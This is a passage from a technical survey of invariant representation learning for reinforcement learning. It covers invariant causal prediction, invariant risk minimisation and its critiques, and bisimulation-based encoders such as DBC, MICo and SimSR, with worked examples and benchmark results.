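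At a 5% significance level, the true set of causes passes with a probability of at least 95%. When it does, any variable common to all the passing subsets must be a true cause. ICP therefore includes a false cause at most 5% of the time, even if we don't know which variables changed between environments. It may leave out real causes, though. With only one environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and ICP returns no causes. CoinRun's training levels amount to one such environment because the coin is always at the end. The search also grows quickly with the number of variables, since 20 variables have more than a million subsets.

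### Invariant risk minimisation

An image has no ready-made list of variables to test. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore proposed learning the representation as well. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for an encoder Φ for which one final predictor w is the best choice in every environment:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must minimise Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) in each environment e

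Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. A small example has a cause X₁, a target Y and an effect X₂:

X₁ = noise of variance v, Y = X₁ + noise of variance v, X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

Let v be 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The best linear predictor from both variables gives X₁ and X₂ weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The best predictor from X₁ alone has a weight of 1 in both, so it is the one that satisfies the constraint. If a later environment fixes X₂ at a million, any rule that uses X₂ fails badly. ICP would reject X₁ here because the spread of the errors differs between environments, whereas IRM only requires the best predictor to be the same.

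Solving the problem exactly would mean refitting w in every environment for each candidate encoder. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

In this version, Φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a multiplier fixed at 1. The slope shows whether scaling every prediction slightly up or down would reduce the loss in that environment. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

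### Why the colour cue loses

To test IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues coloured the images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit was in the range 0–4 or 5–9. The researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. They coloured each image red or green so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test environment it agreed only 10% of the time, which is a correlation shift. These are the average accuracies over ten runs:

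| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the pooled data | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Colour is the better guide in training, but no single level of confidence in it suits both environments. Suppose a predictor uses colour alone and is always 85% confident. It is overconfident where colour is right 80% of the time and underconfident where it is right 90% of the time. For such a predictor, the slope in the penalty equals

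ln(0.85/0.15) × (0.85 − share of images where colour is right)

This comes to about 0.087 in the first environment and −0.087 in the second, so the squared slopes add up to 0.015. A predictor that uses shape with 75% confidence is correctly calibrated in both environments, so it has no penalty. Without the penalty, colour has the lower total loss, at 0.85 against 1.12 for shape. With λ = 100, the total for colour rises to 2.35, while the total for shape stays at 1.12.

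IRM rejects colour only because colour's agreement with the label varies between the two environments. If colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in both, it would also incur no penalty, and IRM would choose it.

### From predicting labels to predicting return

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) brought these ideas to reinforcement learning in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*. They consider a family of environments that share the same hidden states, dynamics and rewards but produce different observations. Their main assumptions are:

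- Each observation comes from only one hidden state, even across environments.
- The variables at one moment affect only the current reward and the variables at the next moment.
- Each environment results from an intervention on a single observed variable, and that variable has no direct or indirect effect on reward.

They also describe a relaxed version in which the noise may depend on the task state, in a way that differs between environments. This allows features like the room colour in the orange example, which the exogenous block MDP excludes.

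ICP looks for the direct causes of a target, but the direct causes of reward are not enough for an agent. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle. Their future values also depend on the velocities of the cart and pole, so an agent needs the velocities to predict return. The agent's representation should therefore include all the causal ancestors of reward, which are its direct causes, their causes at the previous step, and so on. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, states with the same values for these ancestors are equivalent under bisimulation, which the next section covers.

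Their linear algorithm works backwards from the reward to find its ancestors. It stores experience labelled by environment and first runs ICP with the reward as the target. It then runs ICP on the next value of each variable it has found, and repeats this until no new causes appear. To keep the overall risk of a false inclusion below α, each run uses a significance level of α divided by the number of variables.

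This approach inherits ICP's slow search and its restriction to linear relations. The one-sided guarantee is also less useful to an agent than to a scientist, who may be content with an incomplete list of causes. An agent that misses the pole's velocity may be unable to balance it. Missing a variable also ends the search along that branch, so the algorithm may never look for that variable's causes. If a nuisance factor was constant throughout training, no test can rule it out. Zhang and colleagues show that a representation containing such a factor can look valid in every training environment and fail once the factor varies.

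### The version for images

For images, Zhang and colleagues train two encoders. One produces a shared representation, meant to contain the task state, and the other produces an environment-specific representation. A shared dynamics model predicts the next shared representation, and a separate model for each environment predicts the next environment-specific one. A decoder combines the two predictions to reconstruct the next image, while a reward model uses only the shared representation.

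Nothing so far keeps the background out of the shared representation. The researchers therefore train a classifier to name the environment from that representation, and train the shared encoder to make the classifier as uncertain as possible. The full loss is

image prediction error + α_R × reward prediction error − α_C × uncertainty of the classifier

One of their bounds helps to explain the classifier's purpose. It says that the dynamics model's error in a new environment is at most

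δ + 2L × W

where δ is its error in the old environment, W is the distance between the distributions of representations in the two environments, and L limits how sharply the dynamics can change with the representation. If a new background changes the representation, W grows and the guarantee weakens.

However, the classifier makes the distribution of representations similar across environments, whereas ICP requires the relation between the representation and the target to stay the same. In the coloured digits, about half of the images in each training environment are red. Colour alone would therefore give the classifier almost no information about the environment, and training against the classifier would not push the encoder to discard it. Such training can also push the encoder to discard features that matter. For example, if one city has more aggressive drivers than another, driving style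 helps to identify the city, so the encoder is trained to remove it. Arjovsky and colleagues had already warned that matching the distributions of features can enforce the wrong invariance, because the true causes may be distributed differently in different environments.

### What the experiments changed

Zhang and colleagues ran four experiments and reported the results as curves. Only two of the experiments broke a relation between a spurious variable and the task.

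The first experiment used three state variables. The first two each depended on their own past values, and the third was a noisy copy of the second. After training in three environments with different noise, the linear algorithm selected the first two variables. When the third variable was then fixed at new values, a predictor using only the selected variables had no generalisation error, while the error of a predictor using all three grew without limit as the fixed value became more extreme.

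The next two experiments used images of a simulated running robot, Cheetah. In one, the researchers trained models of the dynamics with two background colours and tested them with two others. Their method had a lower error than the same method trained in a single environment, a model trained on the pooled data, and IRM, which the researchers found "very brittle to tune". In the other, the models learned to imitate an expert from two camera angles and were tested on a third. The error on the new angle rose during training for every method, but more slowly for theirs. Both experiments are out-of-distribution tests, and neither background colour nor camera angle predicted the right action in training.

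In the last experiment, the researchers trained SAC to swing up a pole from state variables rather than images. They added a spurious copy of one variable, multiplied by 1 in the first training environment, 2 in the second and 3 in the test. They also added a little noise to the original variable, so the copy was more precise. An agent that relied on the copy would read values 1.5 to 3 times too large in the test. The new method had a much smaller generalisation gap than SAC trained on the pooled data or SAC with an IRM penalty on its critic.

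This changes the relation, but less than a reversal would, because the copy still rises and falls with the original. The result is also a generalisation gap, a measure that Kirk and colleagues advise against using alone.

### How many environments are enough

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, questioned whether data from a few environments is enough to identify the invariant features. They studied a simple model in which one group of features has the same relation to the label in every environment, while another group's relation to the label varies. They assumed unlimited data from each environment, so the problems they found do not come from small samples.

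"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that, when the observation is a linear mixture of the features, IRM's best solution is correct only if there are more training environments than features that vary between them. Otherwise, features that are individually unreliable can combine into one that looks reliable.

Suppose a program has to tell cows from camels, and two background features vary, greenness and brightness, each with noise of variance 1. In the first country, greenness averages 2 for cows and −2 for camels, and brightness averages 1 and −1. In the second country, the two features swap these values. Neither feature alone has a stable relation to the label, but their sum averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both countries. IRM does not penalize using the sum, and using it lowers the training loss, so IRM will favor a predictor that includes it. If the backgrounds are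 reversed in a new country, the sum will indicate the wrong animal. With these two varying features, a third training environment where both average 2 for cows and −2 for camels would have exposed the problem, because the sum would then average 4 for cows instead of 3.

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, with too few environments, a predictor that uses only features that vary between environments can satisfy IRM's constraint and have a lower training error than the invariant predictor. An image may contain hundreds of these varying features.

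The nonlinear case is worse. A predictor can use only the invariant features for inputs that resemble the training data, and all the features elsewhere. With enough varying features, nearly every training example falls in the region where the predictor uses only invariant features, so the penalty is tiny. With 1,000 varying features, one choice of settings leaves fewer than one training example in ten trillion outside that region. In a sufficiently different environment, however, nearly every input falls outside it, and the predictor behaves like one from ordinary training. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough, it can be wrong more than 95% of the time.

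One reply is that the nonlinear theorem shows that a bad predictor exists and scores well, but not that training will find it. Arjovsky and colleagues had no nonlinear guarantee, but they observed that two environments are often enough in practice. However, their coloured digits contained only one spurious feature, so two environments should suffice even by Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear count. The objection is also weaker when the relevant variables are directly observed, as in Zhang and colleagues' linear algorithm, because ICP's guarantees then apply. It is more serious for learning from images, where an encoder has to discover the variables.

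IRM also did poorly on other versions of the coloured digits. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used two colours for each label, mixed 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ordinary training, although a model trained on grey images worked perfectly. If the labels shared no colours, colour would have identified the label equally well in both environments, so IRM would have had no basis for rejecting it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical penalty's failures were easier to see when the invariant feature was colour rather than the digit.

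### A strong result for ordinary training

Two of IRM's four creators soon published a large comparison that favoured ordinary training. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained 45,900 networks with nine methods on seven sets of images, each divided into several environments. They held out one environment at a time for testing. They tuned ordinary training as carefully as the specialised methods, and none of these beat its average accuracy by more than one percentage point.

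The result for the coloured digits depended heavily on how the researchers chose each method's settings:

| Images used to choose the settings | Coloured digits: ordinary | Coloured digits: IRM | All seven sets: ordinary | All seven sets: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From all the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| From one held-out training environment at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
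| From the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM had a clear lead on the coloured digits only when the researchers used images from the test environment to choose its settings. In the training environments, a network that uses colour is more accurate than one that ignores it, so choosing settings by accuracy there selects the wrong network. Holding out a training environment does not solve the problem here, because it leaves IRM with just one environment and no other to compare it with. An agent tuned for training reward faces the same difficulty.

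IRM's small overall lead in the last row comes entirely from the coloured digits. On the other six sets, ordinary training was ahead by about 1.8 points on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the environments in those sets mostly change what the images look like and probably not how an image relates to its label. Ordinary training can do well there because no strong correlation reverses. IRM's creators had similarly argued that when people label pictures according to what they see, the relation between picture and label tends to be stable, and ordinary training has a good chance of finding it. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that IRM adds little when the style of the images changes, but weaker evidence about its value when correlations break.

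Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that each method assumes a particular kind of invariance that nobody can test in advance, and that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They do not claim that better methods are impossible.

### Where the environments come from

These methods need data already divided into environments. A random split produces environments that are all alike, while splitting on an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations or destroy the stable relation. Peters and colleagues show that splitting on a variable the target does not influence, such as one fixed earlier in time, is safe, though it may not reveal all of the target's causes.

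Tomar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead treated each policy that the agent follows during training as an environment. Their method learns to predict each state variable from only those variables that remain useful under different policies. It was meant to predict accurately in unfamiliar states of the same task, and it took state variables as input rather than images. Changing the policy can break correlations that the agent's behaviour creates, like those of the coffee robot, but not correlations built into the world, such as the one between fruit and room colour. The randomised test by Liu and colleagues also compares data from different policies, but it selects the variables that respond to the change, whereas ICP selects predictors whose relation to the target stays the same.

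Other researchers kept several environments but removed the labels. Jabri, Papadakis and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Representation Learning for Generalizable Imitation*, split each observation into a state part and a noise part. Their method slightly alters the noise part in the direction that most disturbs the state part, then uses a decoder to produce the corresponding observation. After several rounds, it trains the encoder to give the original and altered observations the same state representation. Two more losses keep the parts independent and ensure that together they can reconstruct the observation.

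In three simulated control tasks, Jabri and colleagues added spurious variables that were random mixtures of the real ones, with a different mixture in each environment. They also added noise to the real variables so that agents would be more likely to rely on the spurious ones. The agents learned from demonstrations in five environments and were then tested in five new ones without further training. The new method did not receive environment labels, but it had higher average returns than rival methods that did. These tasks changed how the spurious variables related to the real ones, but the agents saw only lists of state variables. A test with images, on the Atari game BeamRider, only rotated the image by new angles. The study therefore does not show that the method can remove a misleading feature from images.

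Theoretical work has continued to rely on varied training data. *Invariant Causal Representation Learning for Generalization in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Hernández Lobato and Schoelkopf, 2022) proved that policies, representations and dynamics models can generalise to unseen environments if the training environments are diverse and differ in suitable ways. The 2026 proof by Cheng and colleagues does not require separate environments, but it still requires varied data.

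## Deep Bisimulation for Control: grouping observations by what follows from them

The methods in the previous section identify irrelevant features by comparing several environments, but bisimulation can work with just one. It treats two observations as equivalent when they lead to the same rewards whatever the agent does next, even if they look nothing alike. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister et al., 2020) turned this older idea into a way of training image encoders, called Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). Exact bisimulation ignores every distractor in an exogenous block MDP, but DBC only approximates it, and most of DBC's known weaknesses come from the approximation.

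### The bisimulation relation and metric

A bisimulation relation divides states into groups. Two states s and t can share a group only if two conditions hold for every action a:

- Both pay the same reward: R(s, a) = R(t, a).
- Both lead to each group G with the same probability: P(G | s, a) = P(G | t, a).

The second condition concerns groups of states rather than individual states, so two views of the same stretch of road can be equivalent even if the next images show different clouds.

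Strict groups are impractical, because a reward difference of 0.001 is enough to separate two states. In 2004, Norm Ferns and colleagues replaced them with a distance, the bisimulation metric. In the form that Zhang and colleagues use, it is

d(s, t) = maxₐ [ (1 − c) × |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c × W(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ]

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move between states to turn one distribution into another. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Although d appears on both sides, the equation has only one solution. One way to find it is to start with all distances at zero and apply the formula repeatedly.

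Suppose c = 0.9 and there are two absorbing states, which the agent can never leave. One gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0. Their distance satisfies d = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × d, so d = 1. Starting from d = 0, repeatedly applying the right-hand side gives 0.1, 0.19, 0.271, and so on, approaching 1.

Two earlier states give no reward. Whatever the agent does, the first leads to the rewarding state with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.4; otherwise they lead to the state with reward 0. Turning one distribution into the other means moving 0.3 of the probability a distance of 1. W is therefore 0.3, and the earlier states are 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 apart.

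Finally, two images can show the same task state, one against a beach and one against a forest. If a new background is drawn at random each step, the rewards and the distributions of next images match under every action, so the distance between the two images is 0. The distance is also 0 if each background lasts for the whole episode, because the equation then becomes d = 0.9 × d. Luo and colleagues prove more generally that in an exogenous block MDP, any two observations with the same task part are at distance 0.

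The metric also assigns distance 0 to an orange in a blue room and an orange in a red one, because picking up either gives a reward of +1. But a learner can only use the pairs it has seen, so if fruit type and room colour are perfectly correlated in training, an encoder that measures room colour fits the distances as well as one that measures fruit type. Zhang and colleagues prove that a representation based on the exact metric keeps the causal ancestors of reward and is robust to spurious correlations, but the proof assumes correct distances between all states, including those missing from training.

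### How DBC trains the encoder

DBC trains the encoder so that the distance between two representations matches the bisimulation distance between the observations. It never reconstructs the image, so this training gives the encoder no reason to store the background. Each round has five steps:

1. The agent encodes its observation as a vector of 50 numbers, acts on it, and stores the observation, action, reward and next observation.
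2. The algorithm draws a batch of 128 stored steps and pairs each with a random partner by shuffling a copy of the batch.
3. SAC updates the actor and the critic. The critic's loss also adjusts the encoder.
4. The encoder takes a step to reduce the loss below.
5. A dynamics model learns to predict the next representation from the present one and the action.

For a pair of stored steps i and j, the encoder's loss is

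( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ × W₂(P̂(· | z̄ᵢ, aᵢ), P̂(· | z̄ⱼ, aⱼ)) )²

The first term is the distance between the two representations, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The other two terms form the target for that distance. P̂ is the dynamics model, and the bars mean that the algorithm treats the target as fixed while it adjusts the encoder. The weights are 1 and γ instead of 1 − c and c, so with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, distances can reach 100 instead of 1.

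Calculating a Wasserstein distance usually means solving an optimisation problem for every pair. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by having the dynamics model output a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. For two Gaussians, the 2-Wasserstein distance, which uses squared costs, has a simple formula:

W₂² = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖Σᵢ^½ − Σⱼ^½‖²

Suppose the rewards are 0.8 and 0.5, the predicted means differ by 3 in one entry and 4 in another, and the covariances are equal. W₂ is then √(9 + 16) = 5, and the target is 0.3 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.25. If the representations are 4 apart, training moves them further apart.

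Echchahed and Castro list the Gaussian assumption among DBC's weaknesses. For example, if a ball may bounce left or right, a Gaussian puts the highest probability in the middle, where the ball never goes. Luo and colleagues found that the published code departs from the formula by using a Huber distance, which replaces any difference below 1 with half its square, so a reward difference of 0.3 counts as 0.045.

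### What happens when the policy reacts to the background

The original metric takes a maximum over all actions, which is intractable when actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints. DBC instead compares what happens under the agent's current policy π:

d^π(s, t) = |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + γ × W(P^π(· | s), P^π(· | t))

Here R^π and P^π are the expected reward and the next-state distribution when π chooses the actions.

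This change can preserve a spurious feature. Suppose training includes a few exceptions to the usual pairing of fruit and room. Suppose also that the agent picks up whatever is in a blue room and leaves whatever is in a red one, and that the episode then ends. The agent gets a reward of 1 for an orange in a blue room and 0 for an orange in a red one, so the distance between these two observations is 1 under d^π but 0 under the original metric. It gets a reward of 0 for both an orange and an apple in red rooms, so the distance between those observations under d^π is 0. The encoder therefore learns to keep the room colour and, in red rooms, to merge the two fruits that the agent needs to tell apart.

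Random exploration weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If the agent picks up 90% of the fruit in blue rooms and 10% in red ones, the two oranges are 0.8 apart, while the orange and apple in red rooms are only 0.2 apart.

The problem disappears if the policy ignores the noise part of the state:

π(a | x) = π(a | x₊) for every action a, whenever x and x₊ have the same task part

*Agent-Controller Representations* (2022), a study of learning from recorded data with exogenous noise, calls such a policy exo-free. Luo and colleagues prove that under an exo-free policy, d^π is zero between any two observations with the same task part.

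However, the condition is partly circular, because DBC's policy acts on the encoder's output and is certain to be exo-free only if the encoder already discards the noise. The result therefore explains how an invariant encoder can stay invariant, but not how it becomes invariant in the first place.

An optimal policy does not guarantee the condition either. Suppose one action pays 1 now and nothing later, while another pays nothing now and 1/γ at the next step. Both have a return of 1, so an optimal policy may choose the first when the background is a beach and the second when it is a forest. The immediate rewards differ by 1, so the metric separates the two backgrounds.

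Even with an exo-free policy, DBC's training target also differs from the metric because it compares individual rewards instead of expected ones. If the agent picks up half of all oranges in either room, the expected reward is 0.5 in both. But in half of the sampled pairs, the agent picked up one orange and left the other, so the average reward difference in the target is 0.5 instead of 0. Luo and colleagues add that many stored rewards come from older policies, while the metric is defined for the current one.

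### What the value bound guarantees

States that are close under the metric should have similar values, so merging them should do little harm. For c ≥ γ, the optimal values of two states differ by at most d(s, t) / (1 − c). With γ = c = 0.9, the two absorbing states are at distance 1 and have values of 10 and 0, so the difference between their values equals the bound of 10.

Zhang and colleagues extend this to an agent that merges states into clusters of radius ε. The optimal value of a state changes by at most

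2ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − c))

With ε = 0.1 and γ = c = 0.99, the bound is 0.2 / 0.0001 = 2,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so this bound guarantees nothing. Limiting the error to 1 would require a cluster radius of 0.00005, on a scale where the largest distance is 1. The bound shows that the error vanishes as the clusters shrink, but it does not explain good performance at practical settings.

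*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) extended the bound to account for an imperfect dynamics model. When γ and c are both 0.99 and the reward term has a weight of 1, as in DBC, a worst-case model error of 0.01 adds 198 to the bound. A smaller c amplifies model errors less but gives less weight to distant rewards. The paper's experiments with c below γ gave surprisingly strong results.

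### The original experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC in nine simulated robot environments from the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten training runs per method. With plain backgrounds, SLAC, a method that learns to reconstruct images, generally did best. When coloured circles drifted behind the robot, DBC kept its performance while the other methods began to decline. With natural videos as backgrounds, DBC did substantially better than SLAC and the other methods.

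*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* also presents a zero-shot test, in which DBC was trained with the drifting circles and evaluated on the videos. The paper takes the resulting curve as evidence that the encoder ignores the background whatever it contains. This out-of-distribution test supports the claim that DBC can filter unfamiliar distractors. But neither the circles nor the videos indicated which action would be rewarded, so the experiment did not test how DBC handles spurious correlations.

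Another experiment tested whether a bisimulation representation suits other tasks that depend on the same features. The researchers froze an encoder trained for walking and successfully used it to learn standing and running. The theory predicts that such an encoder would not help a robot pick up objects, because objects do not affect the reward for walking, so the encoder would ignore them.

The last test used CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. The agent saw a 300-degree view from five cameras and had to drive as far as possible along a highway among 20 other vehicles. Its reward rose with progress and fell with collisions and steering. The two main rivals were SAC, learning directly from images, and DeepMDP, which trains a representation to predict rewards and its own next value. These are the results after 100,000 training steps:

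| | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes (100 m) | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Average distance | 123.2 m | 106.7 m | 179.0 m |
| Crash intensity (lower is better) | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |

DBC drove the furthest, but its crashes were more severe than DeepMDP's. Even the best agent failed in about three out of four episodes, and each result comes from only three training runs.

These results made DBC a standard point of comparison, although it came last in the much broader benchmark covered in the next section.

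### Exploding and collapsing representations

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong identified two ways DBC's training can fail. The representations can grow without limit (explosion) or all become the same (collapse).

The true metric cannot explode. If w is the weight on the reward term, no two states can be further apart than

w × (largest reward − smallest reward) / (1 − c)

which is 100 for DBC with rewards between 0 and 1 and c = γ = 0.99. But DBC's targets come from a learned dynamics model, and nothing keeps its predictions within this range. Suppose the model's predictions are always 2% further apart than the present representations. Even with no difference in reward, the target is 0.99 × 1.02 ≈ 1.01 times the present distance. The encoder moves the representations apart to match, the model learns from the larger representations, and the process repeats.

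Collapse comes from using the current policy. If the policy never reaches a reward, every reward difference is zero, and the only solution is a distance of zero between all states. An encoder that gives every image the same representation then meets the training objective perfectly. But a policy that receives the same vector everywhere has little chance of finding the reward. The original metric avoids this problem as long as some sequence of actions leads to different rewards, because it considers actions that the agent has not chosen.

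Partial collapse can occur when rewards are merely rare. If transitions are deterministic, the average distance between visited states equals the average reward difference times w / (1 − c). If one visited state in 1,000 has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, two randomly chosen states differ in reward by about 0.002 on average. With w = 1 and c = 0.99, their average distance is about 0.2 out of a possible 100.

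Zhang and colleagues had proved that the on-policy metric converges if the policy improves continuously. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong object that a collapsed encoder can itself prevent this improvement. They propose three repairs:

- **A limit on size.** If a representation or a prediction lies outside a ball whose diameter is the largest possible distance, the algorithm moves it to the ball's surface.
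- **Intrinsic rewards.** The agent gets a capped bonus where its dynamics model predicts poorly, which encourages exploration and creates reward differences before it has found any real reward.
- **Inverse dynamics.** The encoder must keep enough information to work out which action led from one observation to the next. A later section covers this signal in detail.

They tested the repairs on a version of cartpole balancing in which the rewarded range of pole angles was 1% of its usual size. DBC's representations grew very large and it performed poorly, while ordinary SAC solved the task. When they added random numbers to the observation as distractors, SAC failed too, but DBC with the size limit and intrinsic rewards succeeded. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, no method succeeded without intrinsic rewards. DBC with intrinsic rewards was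 still unstable until they added the size limit.

On two image-based tasks, the repaired method clearly beat DBC both with and without video backgrounds. Plain SAC performed about as well as the repaired method without the backgrounds and learned only slightly more slowly with them. The repairs therefore removed serious faults in DBC, but these two tasks give little evidence that the metric itself helped much.

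### Newer versions of the metric

Sparse rewards remain a problem for this approach. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the observed reward difference with the difference between samples from a reward model, which outputs a Gaussian whose standard deviation σ has a set minimum. Even if the true rewards and predicted means are all zero, two samples differ by about 1.13σ on average, so the metric cannot collapse to zero.

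This guarantee concerns only the size of the distances, not what they measure, since the noise separates two views of the same state by the same average amount as any other pair. The reward model's training target is more informative than the noise. It is the total reward over several steps, which differs between states that come shortly before a reward and other states. Liang and colleagues report better results than recent competing methods on robot-manipulation and maze tasks.

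*JEPA-Bisim* (2026), a method for agents that plan in a learned model, drops the reward term so that one representation can be used for many tasks. It groups states that evolve alike under the same actions. Without a reward term, however, a distance of zero between all states satisfies the bisimulation equation, so some other part of the training has to keep the representations of different states apart.

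In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify two more faults. The usual reward difference is too imprecise to distinguish some situations, and the weights on present and future differences stay fixed although the importance of those differences changes during training. Their revised metric compares pairs of states and actions, and adjusts the weights.

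Roh, Bae and Choi (2026), in *PAMD*, keep the target and change how the agent measures distance between representations. DBC gives every entry of the vector the same weight. PAMD uses

√( (z − z′)ᵀ G(z, z′) (z − z′) )

where a small network calculates the matrix G from the two representations. G weights some directions more than others, and its form ensures that the distance is never negative. The researchers also fix its overall scale. They compared three versions of DBC, including one whose dynamics model predicts a single next representation instead of a distribution. These are the average returns over five runs:

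| Task | Original DBC | DBC, single prediction | The same with PAMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 696 | 710 | 818 |
| Cheetah | 310 | 350 | 524 |
| Finger | 577 | 630 | 860 |
| Hopper | 67 | 33 | 181 |

When Roh and colleagues let an unrestricted network calculate the distance between representations, performance on a walking task fell substantially. The network could match the targets even with the encoder frozen, so matching them required little learning from the encoder.

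PAMD also performed much better than DBC on Cheetah when natural videos replaced the background. But PAMD could still leave background differences in the representation while giving them very little weight in the distance. The policy uses the representation, not the distance, so a good fit to the metric is weaker evidence of invariance for PAMD than for the original DBC.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

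In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from recorded experience and cannot collect more. *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zang, Li and colleagues, 2023) examines why bisimulation methods often do poorly in this setting.

Their first explanation is missing transitions. Suppose a dataset contains one step from state A to A′ and one from B to B′, both without reward, and nothing after A′ or B′. The true distance between A and B is 0. With γ = 0.99, an encoder can place A and B at distance 5 and A′ and B′ at distance 5.05. The target for A and B is then 0 + 0.99 × 5.05 ≈ 5, so the training error is almost zero although the distance is wrong. An online agent could visit A′ and B′ again and correct the mistake.

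The exo-free condition is also harder to meet offline, because it applies to the policy that collected the data. If that policy reacted to the background, the agent cannot gather new experience to correct the distances.

Zang and colleagues worked with two later methods, MICo and SimSR, which compare individual next states and so do not need DBC's Gaussian formula. To compensate for missing transitions, they used expectile regression, which weights errors by τ when the estimated distance is too small and by 1 − τ when it is too large. Setting τ = 0.5 gives ordinary training. As τ approaches 1, the estimate approaches the largest distance over the actions in the dataset, without relying on unrecorded actions. In tests on state variables, they used 0.6 for SimSR and 0.7 for MICo.

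This limit resembles the original maximum over actions, but the original metric compares two states under the same action, whereas the expectile version can compare them under different actions. If one recorded action in a state gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, two views of that state can have a target distance of at least 1. The repair therefore does not restore the original metric's guarantee against distractors.

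The second problem is that SimSR's distances can be too small to match their targets. SimSR measures distance by the angle between two representations, and this distance cannot exceed 2, but the targets can reach 100 when γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Zang and colleagues rescaled rewards to between 0 and 1 and multiplied reward differences by 1 − γ, which restores the factor of 1 − c from the original metric. SimSR had failed on almost all of 12 datasets of simulated robot movement, but with this change it performed about as well as the same offline learner without a bisimulation encoder. Adding expectile regression improved the results further.

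On eight image-based datasets, the combined changes raised SimSR's total return from 3,507 to 4,043. Expectile regression alone raised MICo's from 2,715 to 3,253. The best of four other representation methods reached 3,571. SimSR's gains were uneven. Its return rose from 360 to 547 on one Cheetah dataset but only from 578 to 580 on expert walking data, where another method scored 850. These comparisons measured how well agents learned from incomplete data and did not test them on new backgrounds.

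## A 370-configuration test of bisimulation-style methods

Agents such as DBC train their encoders with several losses at once, so a high return does not show that the bisimulation metric helped. Luo and colleagues tried to isolate the metric's contribution by comparing five metric-learning methods with two agents that use no metric, in 370 combinations of task and noise. DBC did worse than plain SAC, and adding a metric loss helped little when the encoder was already trained to predict its own next output.

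### DeepMDP's two prediction losses

One of the two baselines was SAC, whose encoder learns only from the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. The other was DeepMDP, a 2019 method by Carles Gelada and colleagues, which adds two prediction losses to SAC. For a stored step from observation x to x′, with action a and reward r, these are

reward prediction: (R̂(z, a) − r)²

self-prediction: −log P̂(z̄′ | z, a)

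z is the representation of x, and z̄′ is the representation of x′. Training treats z̄′ as a fixed target. R̂ and P̂ are small networks trained alongside the encoder. The first loss is low if the representation and action are enough to predict the reward, and the second is low if they are enough to predict the next representation.

These losses match the two conditions for bisimulation, which are equal rewards and equal chances of reaching each group of states. DeepMDP doesn't calculate a distance between two observations, though. In the park with the pond, an encoder that stores the agent's position and ignores the ducks can satisfy both losses, because the position and the action determine the next position.

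However, neither loss forces the encoder to drop the ducks. An encoder that stored everything, including the ducks and their motion, could also predict its next output. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) make this point about a related pair of losses in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, and conclude that the pressure to discard distractors has to come from a limit on how much the representation can hold. Self-prediction can also be solved trivially by giving every observation the same representation. Reward prediction rules that out as long as rewards vary.

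### MICo, SimSR and RAP

The five metric methods were DBC, DBC with the size limit proposed by Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, and three later designs that replace parts of DBC's target:

- **MICo** (Matching under Independent Couplings) does without a dynamics model. It takes the recorded next observation for each member of a pair and uses the distance between those two. The price is that a state can be at a distance from itself. If it leads to A or B with equal probability, two independent draws from the same state differ half the time.
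- **SimSR** works in a similar way but draws the next representations from a learned dynamics model. It gives every representation a length of 1 and measures distance by angle.
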